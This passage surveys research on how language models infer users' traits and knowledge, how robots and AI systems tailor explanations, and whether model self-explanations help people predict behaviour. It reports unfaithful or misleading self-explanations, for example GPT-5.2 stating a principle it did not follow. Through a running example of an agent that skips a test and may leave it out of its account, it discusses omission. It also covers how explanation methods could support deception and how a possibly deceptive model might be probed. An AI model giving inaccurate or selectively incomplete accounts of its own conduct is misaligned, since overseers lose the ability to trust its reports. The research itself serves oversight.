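Models pick up information about the person they are talking to. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, trained linear probes on LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open chatbot, to read its estimate of the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. After the user's last message, they added the start of a chatbot reply, such as "I think the age of this user is", and read the model's activations at the end of that phrase. The probes were 94% to 98% accurate on conversations not used in training.

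The researchers then used steering to change the chatbot's estimate of the user and asked it questions whose answers might depend on that estimate. GPT-4 could tell which answer went with which kind of user in at least 93% of cases. Some of the changes in the answers were helpful, but others weren't. When asked about travel to Hawaii, the chatbot first suggested both direct and connecting flights. After the researchers set its estimate of the user's status to low, it said there were no direct flights.

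A user who received only the second answer could not tell that her apparent income had affected it. Chen and colleagues therefore built a dashboard that displays the four estimates beside the conversation and lets the user change them. The 19 people who tried it generally appreciated seeing the estimates, though most had a background in science or technology. The chatbot misclassified women more often than men.

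The probes' high accuracy may not carry over to real people, because language models wrote the conversations. Their instructions included making sure that the conversation reflected the user's gender, so the probes may have learned how models portray men and women. None of the four traits is a belief, either, and even education is only weak evidence of whether someone knows why a particular test matters.

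*Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) measures something closer to knowledge. The researchers wrote one set of sentences that an expert might say, such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years", and another for novices. They averaged the model's activations for each set and subtracted one average from the other:

e = average for expert sentences − average for novice sentences

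expertise score = (h · e) ÷ ‖e‖

Here h is the activation at the end of a new piece of text, and ‖e‖ is the length of e. A higher score means the model represents the user as more competent. The researchers used the score to look for occupational bias, in which a user's job affects the model's estimate of their competence at something else.

Asking people what they know is often better than guessing, but o3 rarely asked in MindGames. *Clarify User Expertise* (2026) describes agents that question users before tailoring an answer. For example, someone who can apply a concept may not know its limitations, so asking about them helps to separate competent users from experts. *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (2026) makes the more ambitious proposal of letting people inspect and edit the picture of them that a model has built up over months of conversations.

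### Whether higher scores help users

Developers can raise a model's scores on theory-of-mind stories, but the users may not benefit. Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?*, applied four methods to GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B:

- **Foresee and reflect:** a prompt to anticipate what the user needs and might ask next.
- **Perspective-taking:** a prompt to work out what the user knows and wants before answering.
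- **Fine-tuning:** further training on stories and correct answers from Explore Theory-of-Mind, rewritten in the first person.
- **Reinforcement learning:** training that rewards correct answers to such stories. The researchers could apply this only to Llama.

They tested the methods on nine tasks. Seven had a definite goal: solving problems in five school and college subjects with a simulated user, writing code, and editing documents. None of the methods significantly improved performance on any of these seven. GPT-4o's overall score on the five subjects was 83.2% before and between 82.6% and 83.4% afterwards. Llama's physics score fell from 74.8% to 68.2% after fine-tuning.

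The other two tasks were simulated counselling conversations, where the gains were small. The foresee-and-reflect prompt raised GPT-4o's average rating from 7.37 to 7.58 on one set and from 7.36 to 7.54 on the other. But reinforcement learning lowered Llama's ratings for ethical conduct by 0.35 and 0.40 points.

Gong and colleagues also recruited 100 people, half for each model. Each participant discussed a personal problem of their choice, such as poor sleep or a breakup, for three rounds. In each round, they ranked anonymous replies from the original model and its modified versions. With GPT-4o, the average ranks ran from 2.43 for perspective-taking to 2.56 for fine-tuning, with the original at 2.53 (lower is better). The differences were not statistically significant for either model. Participants hardly agreed on the rankings, with agreement of 0.015 for GPT-4o and 0.004 for Llama, where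 1 is perfect agreement.

The test is weaker because not all of these methods raised story scores by much. Perspective-taking slightly lowered both models' scores on a first-person version of ToMi. The exception was reinforcement learning, which raised Llama's ToMi score from 61% to 81%. But this gain brought no visible benefit to users. People ranked that version first 11% of the time, compared with 19% for the original Llama, and its average rank was about the same.

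The design may have hidden real differences between the versions. After each round, the conversation continued from the reply the participant liked best, whichever version had written it. This made it hard to detect whether one version was better at keeping track of the user over several messages. Participants also judged only emotional support, where a sympathetic tone may matter more than an accurate idea of what someone knows.

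Their comments were more informative than the rankings. Some complained that the models "just jump into solutions" without asking about their situation, or repeated advice they had already tried. Others said they felt down and thought a model overreacted by recommending professional help. Some wanted sympathy first and others wanted a short list of things to do, so no single style could have pleased everyone.

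### Comparing replies to different users

To find out whether an answer changes as it should, a tester can ask the same question twice and alter only what the model knows about the user. Three common failures show up in different comparisons:

| Failure | What to change | What should happen | Sign of the failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing with the user's error, known as sycophancy | Add "I'm sure people use only 10% of their brains" | The reply acknowledges the belief and gives the same facts as before | The model now supports the 10% figure, or no longer disputes it |
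| Stereotyping from a few cues | Add a remark that suggests a low income | The same flights to Hawaii appear, perhaps with the cheapest first | The direct flights disappear |
| Answering every user alike | Add a list of sleep remedies the user has tried | The reply suggests something else | The same remedies come back |

Each version needs several runs because a model's replies vary even when the prompt is the same. The comparisons also have to be used together, because a model can avoid stereotyping users by ignoring everything about them, or avoid answering them all alike by adapting to every detail. The engineer's agent should explain more if she says she is new to the project, but it should report the skipped test regardless of her experience or how sure she sounds that all the tests ran.

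## Fitting an explanation to the person who receives it

Almost every event has more causes than people want to hear about, so even if the engineer's agent represents her beliefs accurately, it still has to choose which causes to tell her. It may have skipped the test because a server was down, because it had a deadline, and because nobody had told it to wait.

*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2018) draws on more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science about how people explain things to each other. Miller argues that people pick one or two causes out of many to suit a particular listener, and leave out what they think the listener already knows. An AI system that explains itself to people therefore needs a theory of mind, or at least a record of what it has already told them.

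In one experiment that Miller describes, participants read a police report about George, who had assaulted someone after a school fight. They then explained the assault to another person, who was secretly one of the researchers. The researchers told some participants that this person already knew about George, and others that the person knew about the circumstances of the fight. Participants chose causes they thought the listener hadn't heard about, so the two groups explained the same assault differently.

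Adding a few extra facts to be safe can do harm. In another experiment, people predicted a student's grades after learning that he studied either 3 or 31 hours a week. When the researchers added irrelevant facts about him, people predicted higher grades for the 3-hour student and lower grades for the 31-hour student. The participants apparently assumed that the facts mattered, since the effect disappeared when the researchers said they had picked the facts at random.

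The right explanation also depends on what the listener expected instead. Miller imagines a program that labels pictures of insects and spiders. If a user who expected "beetle" asks why it labelled a picture "spider", the program can point out that the animal has eight legs and beetles have six. The leg count doesn't help if she had expected "octopus", because she needs to know that the program can't label anything as an octopus.

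### What the explainer thinks the listener believes

*Towards the Role of Theory of Mind in Explanation* (Shvo, Klassen and McIlraith, 2020) defines explanation in terms of beliefs. In its example, Mary, Bob and Tom share a house with a hole in the roof. It rains overnight, and the floor gets wet. Bob knows about the hole, but he sleeps in a room without windows and didn't notice the rain. Tom has just come back from a trip, so he noticed the rain but doesn't know about the hole. Mary explains the wet floor to Bob by telling him that it rained, and to Tom by telling him about the hole. If she swapped the two explanations, neither man would learn anything.

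On their definition, a statement α explains a fact β to listener i if

[α]ᵢ(Bᵢβ ∧ ¬Bᵢ⊥)

Here [α]ᵢ means "after i revises their beliefs to include α", Bᵢ means "i believes that", and ⊥ is a contradiction. So after Bob revises his beliefs to include the fact that it rained, he must believe that the floor is wet, and his beliefs must not contradict each other.

Mary can't check this directly, because she can't see what Bob believes. She has to rely on her own beliefs about his beliefs, and if these are wrong, her explanation can go wrong in several ways:

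| What Mary wrongly thinks | What she tells Bob | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Bob doesn't know about the hole | It rained, and there is a hole in the roof | He understands, but has to listen to something he already knew |
| Bob knows about the rain but not the hole | There is a hole in the roof | He learns nothing and still has no reason to think the floor is wet |
| Bob already knows that the floor is wet | Nothing | He doesn't find out |

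The last mistake is the most dangerous for the engineer. An agent that assumes she knows about the skipped test has no reason to mention it, even if it explains well. Shvo and colleagues suggest that an explainer who may be wrong about the listener should ask questions, especially after an explanation has failed.

The definition does not require α to be true. If Mary falsely says that Tom poured water all over the floor, and Bob believes her, she has explained the wet floor to him as well as if it were true. For an explanation to be what Shvo and colleagues call subjectively truthful, the explainer must also believe it, which excludes lies but not honest mistakes.

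### Correcting only the beliefs that matter

Researchers at Arizona State University turned a similar idea into a method that a robot can use. They work on planners, programs that search for the lowest-cost sequence of actions that reaches a goal. A planner needs a model of its task, which covers the starting situation, the goal, and each action's cost, requirements and effects.

Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017) reasoned in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* that a robot's best plan needs no explanation if the listener has the same model as the robot and can plan equally well. If a listener who can plan equally well is puzzled by the plan, her model must differ from the robot's. The robot could switch to the plan she expects, but that plan may be inefficient or impossible. Otherwise, it can explain its decision by correcting only those of her beliefs that make the decision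 look wrong, which is called model reconciliation.

Let M_R be the robot's model, M_H its estimate of the listener's model, and π the robot's plan. C(π, M) is the cost of the plan according to model M, and C_best(M) is the cost of the cheapest plan in that model. D is the set of all corrections that would change something in M_H to match M_R. The robot looks for a set of corrections E that will

minimise |E| over E ⊆ D, subject to C(π, M_H + E) = C_best(M_H + E)

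In words, it looks for the fewest corrections after which the listener can't think of a better plan.

Suppose a hospital robot takes a 12-step route to a ward. A nurse expects a 7-step route because she thinks a door on the way is open. Her model differs from the robot's in five respects: she doesn't know that the door is locked, the charging station has moved, a lift in another wing is out of order, a storeroom light has failed, and a medicine fridge has stopped working. Only the door affects the route.

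| What the robot tells the nurse | Short route, in her model | Long route, in her model | Does the long route look best? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7 steps | 12 steps | No |
| The lift is out of order | 7 steps | 12 steps | No |
| The door is locked | impossible | 12 steps | Yes |
| All five facts | impossible | 12 steps | Yes |

The whole explanation is therefore "The door is locked." The robot wouldn't have found it by describing only the actions in its own plan, because the door isn't on its route.

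To find the smallest set, the robot starts from the nurse's model and tries one correction at a time, then pairs, and so on. After each change it works out the best plan again, and it stops when its own plan is the best. Five differences allow 2⁵ = 32 sets of corrections, but 30 would allow more than a billion. The researchers speed up the search by first trying corrections that affect the robot's plan or the one the nurse expects. They also offer a faster approximation, but it doesn't guarantee that the robot's plan will look best to the nurse.

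### When the robot is wrong about the listener

Now suppose the nurse already knew the door was locked but thinks the robot can unlock it in one extra step, so she expects the route to take 8 steps. The robot still assumes she thinks the door is open, so it tells her that the door is locked. According to its estimate of her model, the 12-step route should now look best to her. But her actual model hasn't changed, so the route still looks 4 steps too long. She needed to hear that the robot can't unlock doors.

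The original method assumed that the robot knew the listener's model. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) describes a later version that handles uncertainty about that model by finding an explanation that works for every model the listener might have. Here the robot could say, "The door is locked, and I can't unlock it." That would satisfy a nurse with either misunderstanding, but such explanations get longer as the number of possible misunderstandings grows.

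The robot can also let her ask about an alternative, such as "Why didn't you go through the door?" Her question shows what she expected, so the robot only has to show that its plan is at least as good as that alternative.

A minimal explanation can also stop working later. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati, 2024) gives the example of Fetch, a real robot that may fall over if it moves without first tucking in its arm and lowering its torso. To carry a block across a room, it picks up the block, tucks in its arm, moves, and puts the block down. A user who doesn't know about the risk thinks tucking in the arm wastes time. One correction, that the robot can't move until its arm is tucked in, is enough to explain this step.

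Suppose she later learns that the torso must also be low. The plan looks wrong again, because she doesn't know that tucking in the arm lowers the torso too. The robot could have avoided this by instead telling her at the start that tucking in the arm lowers the torso and that the robot can't move until its torso is low. The plan would then still make sense to her whatever else she learned from the robot's model. This longer explanation is better suited to people who will work with the robot for a long time.

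The number of corrections is only a rough measure of how easy an explanation is to understand. Several sets of corrections may tie for the smallest, and *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) reports that users value some of these sets more than others, even though they are equivalent in theory. The method also assumes that the listener can work out the best plan from the corrected facts. A listener who can't may need to see an alternative plan and what it would take to carry out.

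### Trying model reconciliation with people

In a follow-up with the same main title, *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018) tested whether people naturally explain plans this way. They gave 22 university students maps of a building after a disaster. Each student had an accurate map with a planned route, and a teammate's map that showed some of the rubble in the wrong places. The students had to correct the teammate's map to convince the teammate that the route was possible and the best one.

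Twelve participants received only these instructions, and they mostly corrected every difference between the maps. The other ten were also told to use as little information as possible, and they mostly gave the smallest sufficient explanation. So people can find minimal explanations, but they don't necessarily prefer them when there is little to explain and no hurry. Participants were also more confident that corrections to the map were necessary than that they were sufficient, and many added written notes.

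In another study, participants received such explanations from a simulated robot. According to Sreedharan and colleagues, most could correctly judge whether the robot's plans would work and were the best available, and most found the explanations useful. In both studies, the researchers had decided what was on each map, so nobody had to work out what the listener believed, which is usually the hardest part outside the laboratory.

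### Finding out which beliefs the listener doesn't share

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 try to tailor explanations using less knowledge of the listener. *Finding Uncommon Ground* (Spillner, Zargham and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a household robot record how much evidence it has that its user shares each of its beliefs. The evidence is strongest if she has stated the belief, weaker if she has seen the fact or followed the rule, and weakest if the robot has only acted on the belief without her objecting. When she asks for an explanation, the robot tells her whichever relevant belief it has the least evidence that she shares.

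In their example, the robot puts a birthday cake on the patio because the cake must stay cool, it is too big for the fridge, and the patio is cold today. Its user already knows that the cake must stay cool and won't fit in the fridge, but she expected to find it in the hallway because she doesn't know how cold it is outside. The robot has no evidence that she knows the temperature, so it tells her that the patio is cold. Another user might need to be told that the cake doesn't fit in the fridge.

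This is a sensible way to guess, but someone may know a fact even when the robot has no evidence that she does. The robot may also have no evidence for several beliefs, and then it can't tell which one to mention. Spillner and colleagues didn't test their proposal with users.

Persiani and Hellström (2025), in *Informative Communication of Robot Plans*, studied which parts of a plan a robot should mention first. From the user's point of view, the information she gains from a statement o about the plan is

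gain(o) = log₂ P(o | the robot's plan) − log₂ P(o)

where P(o) is an average over all the plans she thinks the robot might have. Suppose she considers four plans equally likely, and the robot will mention any action that its plan contains. If all four plans pass through the central corridor, saying so gives her log₂ 1 − log₂ 1 = 0 bits. If only one of them includes picking up a red circle, hearing about the circle gives her log₂ 1 − log₂ 0.25 = 2 bits, which is enough to identify the plan.

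Ten people tried to guess a warehouse robot's goal from three options as it revealed its plan one action at a time. When it gave the most informative actions first, they were right 85% of the time after hearing a fifth of the plan, or about two actions. When it revealed the plan backwards, they needed half of it to do as well. When it revealed the plan in order, they needed almost all of it. The difference is large, but the experiment was very small. It also concerned what the robot was going to do, whereas someone asking for an explanation often wants to know why.

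(The latest references in these two papers are from 2022 and 2021, so the work is probably older than its publication dates suggest.)

A more recent system uses a language model to work out what the user believes from her question. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (Besch, Mai and colleagues, 2026) describes this system, built for a wheelchair with a robotic arm that helps people with severe motor impairments. If the user asks why the robot can't pick up the greenish cup, she evidently thinks the robot can see one. The language model compares her question with the robot's records of the objects it knows, the objects it can currently see, and the actions it can perform, then tells her where her expectations differ from the records.

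The user can also correct the robot. If it says it can't open a drawer because the drawer is already open, she can reply that the drawer is closed, and the robot will change its record. In the hospital example, only the nurse's beliefs could change, even if the robot was wrong about the door.

Besch and colleagues tested the system on 40 recorded or invented situations, running each three times. It correctly explained every failure that involved a missing object, and 79% of those in which some condition for the action wasn't met. Many of the errors came from obscure names in the robot's records. For example, the robot listed a kitchen cabinet by its product name, "ikea_bagganas", which the language model sometimes took for a bag. Adding a short dictionary raised the score to 92%. The scores average the marks given by one researcher and by the same language model that wrote the explanations,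 though the two sets of marks agreed closely. The researchers haven't yet tested whether the explanations help the people who would use the wheelchair.

*Bi-Directional Mental Model Reconciliation for Human-Robot Interaction with Large Language Models* (2025) also lets the person and the robot correct each other. Its experiment with people was still a proposal when the paper appeared in the *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind*. In the planned tests, both sides may lack information, but neither holds false beliefs. The tests therefore avoid the serious problem of a mistaken user giving the robot a false belief.

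### Whether a well-fitted explanation is true

An explanation may suit the listener perfectly without giving the real reason for what the system did. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it matches the process that produced the answer or action. Users can say whether an explanation was clear and convincing, but they usually can't tell whether it was faithful.

Studies of robots have rarely checked whether explanations are faithful to the robot's internal reasoning. *Theory of Mind for Explainable Human-Robot Interaction* (Bauer, Gachot and colleagues, 2025) reviewed eight studies and found that all of them tested people's reactions but none checked faithfulness. The review is small and its criteria are rough. For instance, it counted any evaluation by people as an assessment of whether the explanations were plausible. But the finding about faithfulness doesn't depend on that criterion,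 and it means that good ratings in these studies are little evidence that the explanations were accurate.

The methods in this section offer different guarantees:

| Method | What it guarantees | What else has to be right |
|---|---|---|
| Shvo and colleagues' basic definition | Nothing about truth | – |
| The same, with subjective truthfulness | The explainer believes the explanation | The explainer's beliefs |
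| Model reconciliation | Every correction matches the robot's model | The robot's model of the world |
| Persiani and Hellström's informative plans | Every action mentioned is in the robot's plan | The robot has to follow the plan |
| Spillner and colleagues' least-shared belief | The robot used that belief in its reasoning | The belief itself |
| Besch and colleagues' wheelchair robot | Nothing, although the answers draw on the robot's records | The records, and the language model's reading of them |

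Persiani and Hellström's formula guarantees that the robot will never choose a false statement about its plan. If the plan doesn't contain an action, the probability of mentioning that action given the plan is 0, and log₂ 0 is minus infinity.

In model reconciliation, the guarantee comes from choosing corrections only from D, the set of real differences between the models. Without that restriction, the robot could make the long route look best just as effectively by falsely telling the nurse that the corridor behind the door is flooded. Sreedharan and colleagues acknowledge that the same methods can support lies and deception.

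True corrections can also leave out something important. The robot doesn't tell the nurse that the medicine fridge has stopped working, because the fridge doesn't affect its route, but she would probably rather know about the fridge than the door. Similarly, an agent could truthfully explain to the engineer why a release took so long without mentioning the skipped test. Model reconciliation selects only what matters to the plan being explained, so an overseer needs another way to learn about anything else.

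We have good reason to expect a planner's true correction to be faithful too, because the planner derives its route from its model, and the locked door rules out the shorter route. When a language model explains its own answer, we usually have no such list of facts that we know it used to derive the answer. It could mention a cause that the user finds convincing but that played no part in producing the answer. Fitting the explanation to her beliefs would make this harder for her to notice.

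### Letting a model teach people about itself

Kim, Hewitt and colleagues at Google DeepMind nevertheless argue, in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025), that language models should take an active part in explaining themselves. They use "agentic interpretability" to mean a conversation in which a model works out what the user knows and uses this to help her understand the model. The model should take the initiative, for example by clearing up a confusion she hasn't asked about. They contrast this with "inspective" interpretability, in which researchers examine the model's internals, as in the probing and patching experiments.

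Kim and colleagues compare the model to a teacher who succeeds only if the student understands. Kim had earlier helped teach chess grandmasters some of the concepts used by AlphaZero, a program that plays better than any human. They imagine a version of AlphaZero that could talk to its students. If it found that a player understood sacrifices but struggled with complex positions, it could set her puzzles slightly too hard to solve alone and guide her through them. They also imagine a model that can draw on the whole history of a software project, including its failed experiments, and point out patterns its developers have missed.

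They value people's understanding of AI for its own sake, and worry that without such help people will fall further behind as models improve. They also argue that a model with no information about its user would have to guess what she needed, or give long explanations in the hope of covering it. But these are only proposals. A model would need to estimate a user's knowledge well, and models often misjudge what people find difficult, as the experiments with exam questions showed. The method is also hard to test, because each user's replies change the explanation she receives.

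Kim and colleagues say that their approach, agentic interpretability, relies on the model's cooperation. If a model is deceiving people, the approach may not be the right tool, and a conversation could miss some of the model's most important behaviour. For high-stakes safety work, such as checking a model for hidden goals, they think inspective methods may be a better fit.

Kim and colleagues suggest that researchers could question a model that might be deceptive while changing its internal activity, for example by switching off some connections, and compare its account with what they observe. A lying model would have to keep its account consistent with evidence it didn't control. Kim and colleagues haven't tried this. It would work only if the researchers could interpret what they saw inside the model, so they would be relying on the inspection to judge whether to believe the explanation.

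## Measuring whether an explanation lets people predict the model

Suppose the agent tells the engineer that it skipped a test because a server was down. The explanation fits what she knows, and she feels she understands the agent. If she does, she should be able to predict what it will do next week, when the server is working but the deadline is an hour away. If she expects it to run every test and it skips one again, she learned less from the explanation than she thought.

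Asking people whether they feel they understand a model is a poor test of an explanation, because a clear and plausible explanation can produce that feeling without helping them predict anything. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked 28 people to predict how GPT-4 would answer yes-or-no questions and to rate their confidence from 1 to 5. When participants could also read GPT-4's explanations, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%.

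### Counting correct predictions

This kind of test measures counterfactual simulatability, which is how far an explanation helps someone predict what a model would do on changed inputs. It has four steps:

1. Show the reader a question and the model's answer.
2. Show a changed version of the question and ask how the model will answer it.
3. Show the model's explanation of its original answer and ask for the prediction again.
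4. Put the changed question to the model and mark both predictions against its actual answer.

The reader has to predict the model's answer even if she thinks it will be wrong. The value of the explanation is the gain in accuracy:

gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

If readers predict 60 of 100 answers correctly without the explanations and 75 with them, the explanations improve accuracy by 15 percentage points. A tester who measured only accuracy with the explanations would greatly overestimate how much they help, because readers could make most of those predictions from the original answers alone.

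Readers who start with 90 correct predictions can gain at most 10 points. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore divide the gain by the largest gain possible. In the example, this normalised gain is

(0.75 − 0.60) ÷ (1 − 0.60) = 0.375

so the explanations delivered 37.5% of the possible improvement.

A negative gain means that the explanations misled readers more often than they helped. If the number of correct predictions falls from 60 to 50, the explanations spoiled ten more predictions than they corrected. Explanations can also change many predictions and still produce a gain of zero, for example by correcting 20 and spoiling 20 others.

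A faithful explanation should usually help people predict the model better, since it identifies what the answer depended on. But an explanation can also improve predictions by including useful facts that played no part in producing the answer, so better predictions are only indirect evidence of faithfulness.

### People and AI judges with the same explanations

Hong and Roth took their questions from StrategyQA, a collection of yes-or-no questions, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop, that depend on unstated facts. They gave people 50 questions, each with seven changed versions. Language models wrote three of the versions when asked for a follow-up question. The other four reversed an assumption, replaced a key word with a related one, changed a word such as "all" to "some", or added a relevant fact.

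One question was whether Dustin Hoffman's Oscars could replace the pins in a bowling alley. GPT-4 said no, because Oscars and bowling pins have different purposes, shapes and weights, and the game would damage the Oscars. The changed question supposed that someone had modified the Oscars to meet the size, shape and weight specifications for pins. The objections about shape and weight no longer apply, which suggests that GPT-4 will say yes, but the Oscars are still awards and the ball might still damage them, so a reader who fully understands the explanation may still not know what GPT-4 would answer.

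Seeing the explanation helped people most when the changed question added a fact, raising their accuracy by 6 points. It lowered their accuracy by 2 points on questions written by GPT-3.5. When the question reversed an assumption, people were right 36% of the time without the explanation and 40% with it, both worse than the 50% they would get by guessing. They may have expected a reversed assumption to reverse the answer more often than it did.

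The overall gain of 2 points, from about 700 predictions with and without explanations, is small enough to be due to chance. Participants also always saw the explanations second, so some of their extra confidence may have come from seeing the same questions again. No comparison group saw the questions twice without explanations.

Participants' comments suggest that they predicted well when the explanation stated a rule that applied directly to the changed question. But a persuasive detail could mislead them. After reading an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, one participant inferred that the model would call police work dangerous. The researchers give this as an example of an explanation distracting someone from a correct prediction.

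AI judges seemed to benefit much more. Averaged over the explained models and kinds of question, the gain was about 30 points for GPT-3.5 as the judge and about 15 points for the stronger GPT-4.1. But the AI judges could decline to guess, which counted as a wrong prediction, while people always had to choose yes or no. Much of the AI judges' gain came from declining less often once they had an explanation.

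To make the comparison fairer, the table replaces each declined prediction with a coin toss, which would be right half the time. It covers changed questions written by GPT-4. The AI judges saw GPT-4's step-by-step explanations, while people saw a smaller set of questions with a mixture of explanations.

| Who predicted GPT-4's answers | Share of questions they guessed | Correct, counting declined as wrong | Correct, with coin tosses |
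|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 57% → 91% | 48% → 81% | 69% → 85% |
| GPT-4.1 | 77% → 92% | 66% → 81% | 78% → 85% |
| People | all | 46% → 47% | 46% → 47% |

The coin tosses halve the gains, to about 16 points for GPT-3.5 and 7 for GPT-4.1. The explanations still seem to have helped the AI judges more than people, but the difference is much smaller than in the original figures.

The explanations came from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.3, all of which are now old, so the study is better evidence about how to test explanations than about how well current models explain themselves.

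### A more favourable result with patients and employees

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 more recent models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. In a typical question, a model read a few details about a patient, such as his age, cholesterol and type of chest pain, and judged whether he had heart disease. The changed question described a patient who differed in one or two of these details. In other questions, the model judged whether an employee would leave, whether a person earned over $50,000 a year, or which group of people a self-driving car should hit.

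Five AI models made predictions on 7,000 pairs of questions. On average, explanations from each of the 18 models raised prediction accuracy, with gains ranging from 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, or 11% to 37% of the possible improvement. GPT-5.2's explanations, for example, raised accuracy from 72.5% to 82.1%.

The gain depended on the predictor as well as the explanation. The three weaker predictors gained about 11 or 12 points, while the two stronger ones gained only about 5 because they had less room to improve. Without explanations, the weaker predictors also wrongly expected the model to change its answer in 30% to 39% of the cases where it didn't. Explanations roughly halved that rate, so part of the gain came from correcting a bias in the predictors.

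The researchers also replaced each model's explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. The replacements were nearly as helpful. In the GPT-5 family, which showed the largest difference, the normalised gain was 35.9% with a model's own explanations and 31.7% with the replacements. Mayne and colleagues take the difference as evidence that models have some special knowledge of themselves. But the difference is small, so another model's reasons could have provided most of the benefit.

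Between 5% and 15% of explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors predicted incorrectly after reading them. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, and explained that it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. A reader who believed the stated principle would have predicted that it would continue straight.

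Explanations helped least with these moral dilemmas, where the average normalised gain was only 6%, compared with 43% for questions about diabetes. For one model, Gemma-3-12B, the gain on the dilemmas was −30%. An overall average can therefore hide a subject on which a model's explanations make predictions of its behaviour worse.

### No gain when the behaviour was odd

The patients' descriptions contained only a few features, any of which might matter. In ordinary use, almost anything in a long prompt could cause a model's behaviour. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues studied such cases in *Would This Change Your Answer?* (August 2026).

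The researchers ran models on large numbers of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and had another AI system look for unexpected behaviour. In one case, Gemma-3-27B was explaining a program with a function called randomNum(max, min) and said that randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 9, when the real range is 2 to 11. It made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 replies. When the investigating system renamed max and min to a and b, the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30, so Gemma had apparently relied on the names instead of the arithmetic.

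To test explanations, the researchers asked two Qwen models why they had behaved as they did. Five AI predictors then judged, with and without these explanations, whether particular edits to the prompt would change the behaviour. The explanations did not improve the predictions, whether the predictor was fairly weak or as strong as Claude Opus 4.8.

The researchers then trained the Qwen models on tens of thousands of explanations that the investigating systems had written after running experiments. The trained models' explanations helped the weaker predictors but made the stronger ones less accurate. These explanations included specific edits, stated with great confidence, and were often wrong. The stronger predictors could already work out a good deal from the conversation, so a wrong explanation could reduce their accuracy more.

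Looking inside the models didn't help either. Karvonen and colleagues gave predictors three tools that turn activations into descriptions or lists of concepts. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Opus 4.8 scored 0.814 from the conversation alone and between 0.808 and 0.812 with each tool. The tools' output often included both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never identified one as the cause of the other.

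The strength of the predictors can't fully explain why explanations helped Mayne and colleagues' predictors but not these, because even the weaker predictors here gained nothing from the untrained models' explanations. The choice of models can't fully explain it either, because Qwen3-8B was in both studies, and its explanations produced a gain of 8 points on the patients and similar questions but none on the odd behaviour. The model could reason before answering in the first study but not in the second, which may have made some difference.

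The task probably mattered most. If a model says that a patient's chest pain made heart disease likely, a reader can apply this directly to the next patient. The August study selected surprising behaviour, and the model had to find its cause among many possibilities. However, the study's explanations came from only two models, both from the Qwen family, so it doesn't show that the leading closed models would do as badly.

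### Choosing or training better explanations

The form of an explanation also makes a difference. In June 2026, Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, compared several forms on one task. Three small open models answered questions about a passage from Wikipedia, and GPT-5-mini predicted their answers to other questions about the same passage. The table gives the range of gains across the three models:

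| What the predictor received | Gain in exactly correct predictions |
|---|---|
| The model's step-by-step reasoning before it answered | 18 to 24 points |
| The sentence that most influenced the answer | 10 to 17 points |
| That sentence, with its most influential word pointed out | 8 to 9 points |
| An explanation the model wrote after answering | 3 to 4 points |
| A fluent rewriting of the most influential evidence | about 2 points |
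| The single most influential word | −1 to 1 point |

The researchers identified the influential sentences and words by altering the passage and seeing how the answer changed. This evidence was less useful in fluent prose than in a stiff template that quoted the influential sentence. So how well written an explanation seems is a poor guide to how much it will help a reader predict the model.

Much of the large gain from step-by-step reasoning came from what the predictor learned about the passage rather than about the model. Reasoning from the Llama model raised accuracy at predicting Llama by 24 points, but it also raised accuracy at predicting the other two models by an average of 18 points. In one example, the passage mentioned an Office of Western Medicine but no Office of Eastern Medicine. Reading this in the model's reasoning helped the predictor see that the model would decline to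 give a founding date for the Eastern office, as any careful reader might.

In Hong and Roth's January study, by contrast, AI judges gained about as much from explanations written after the answer as from step-by-step reasoning. Its changed questions didn't share a passage with the originals, so restating facts from a passage couldn't help. This may explain the difference, though the two studies also used different models.

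Another approach is to train a model until what it says about itself matches what it does. Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) tried this with Llama-3.1-8B in *Self-CTRL*. They asked the model for a rule describing how it handles a type of request, such as requests that encourage discrimination, and separately gave it a request of that type. Copies of the model then judged whether its response fitted the rule, and the training rewarded a good fit.

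The researchers could use the reward to change Llama's rules, its behaviour, or both. Changing the rules raised the normalised gain from −0.09 to 0.81 for another AI model predicting whether Llama would refuse a request. In a further test, the other model wrote requests that Llama should refuse under its rules. Llama refused 36% of them before the training and 92% afterwards.

Changing the model's behaviour instead made it safer but no easier to predict. The share of harmful requests that succeeded fell from 15% to 0.5%, but the normalised gain was −0.29. A model can follow its own rule more closely without the rule becoming clear enough for others to predict its behaviour.

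The model also tended to take a shortcut by giving "be safe" as the principle it followed. Almost any response can be made to fit that principle, so a reader can't use it to predict which requests the model will refuse. Pres and colleagues discouraged such rules by requiring the model to name what it would and wouldn't write, and by using judges with conflicting ethical views, who would tend to disagree about a vague rule.

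These results look much better than those of Karvonen and colleagues, perhaps because the training differed. Pres's team rewarded explanations for matching the model's own behaviour, whereas Karvonen's team trained models to imitate explanations written by another system. Pres's task was also narrower, since the predictor only had to say whether the model would refuse.

### The picture people already have of the AI

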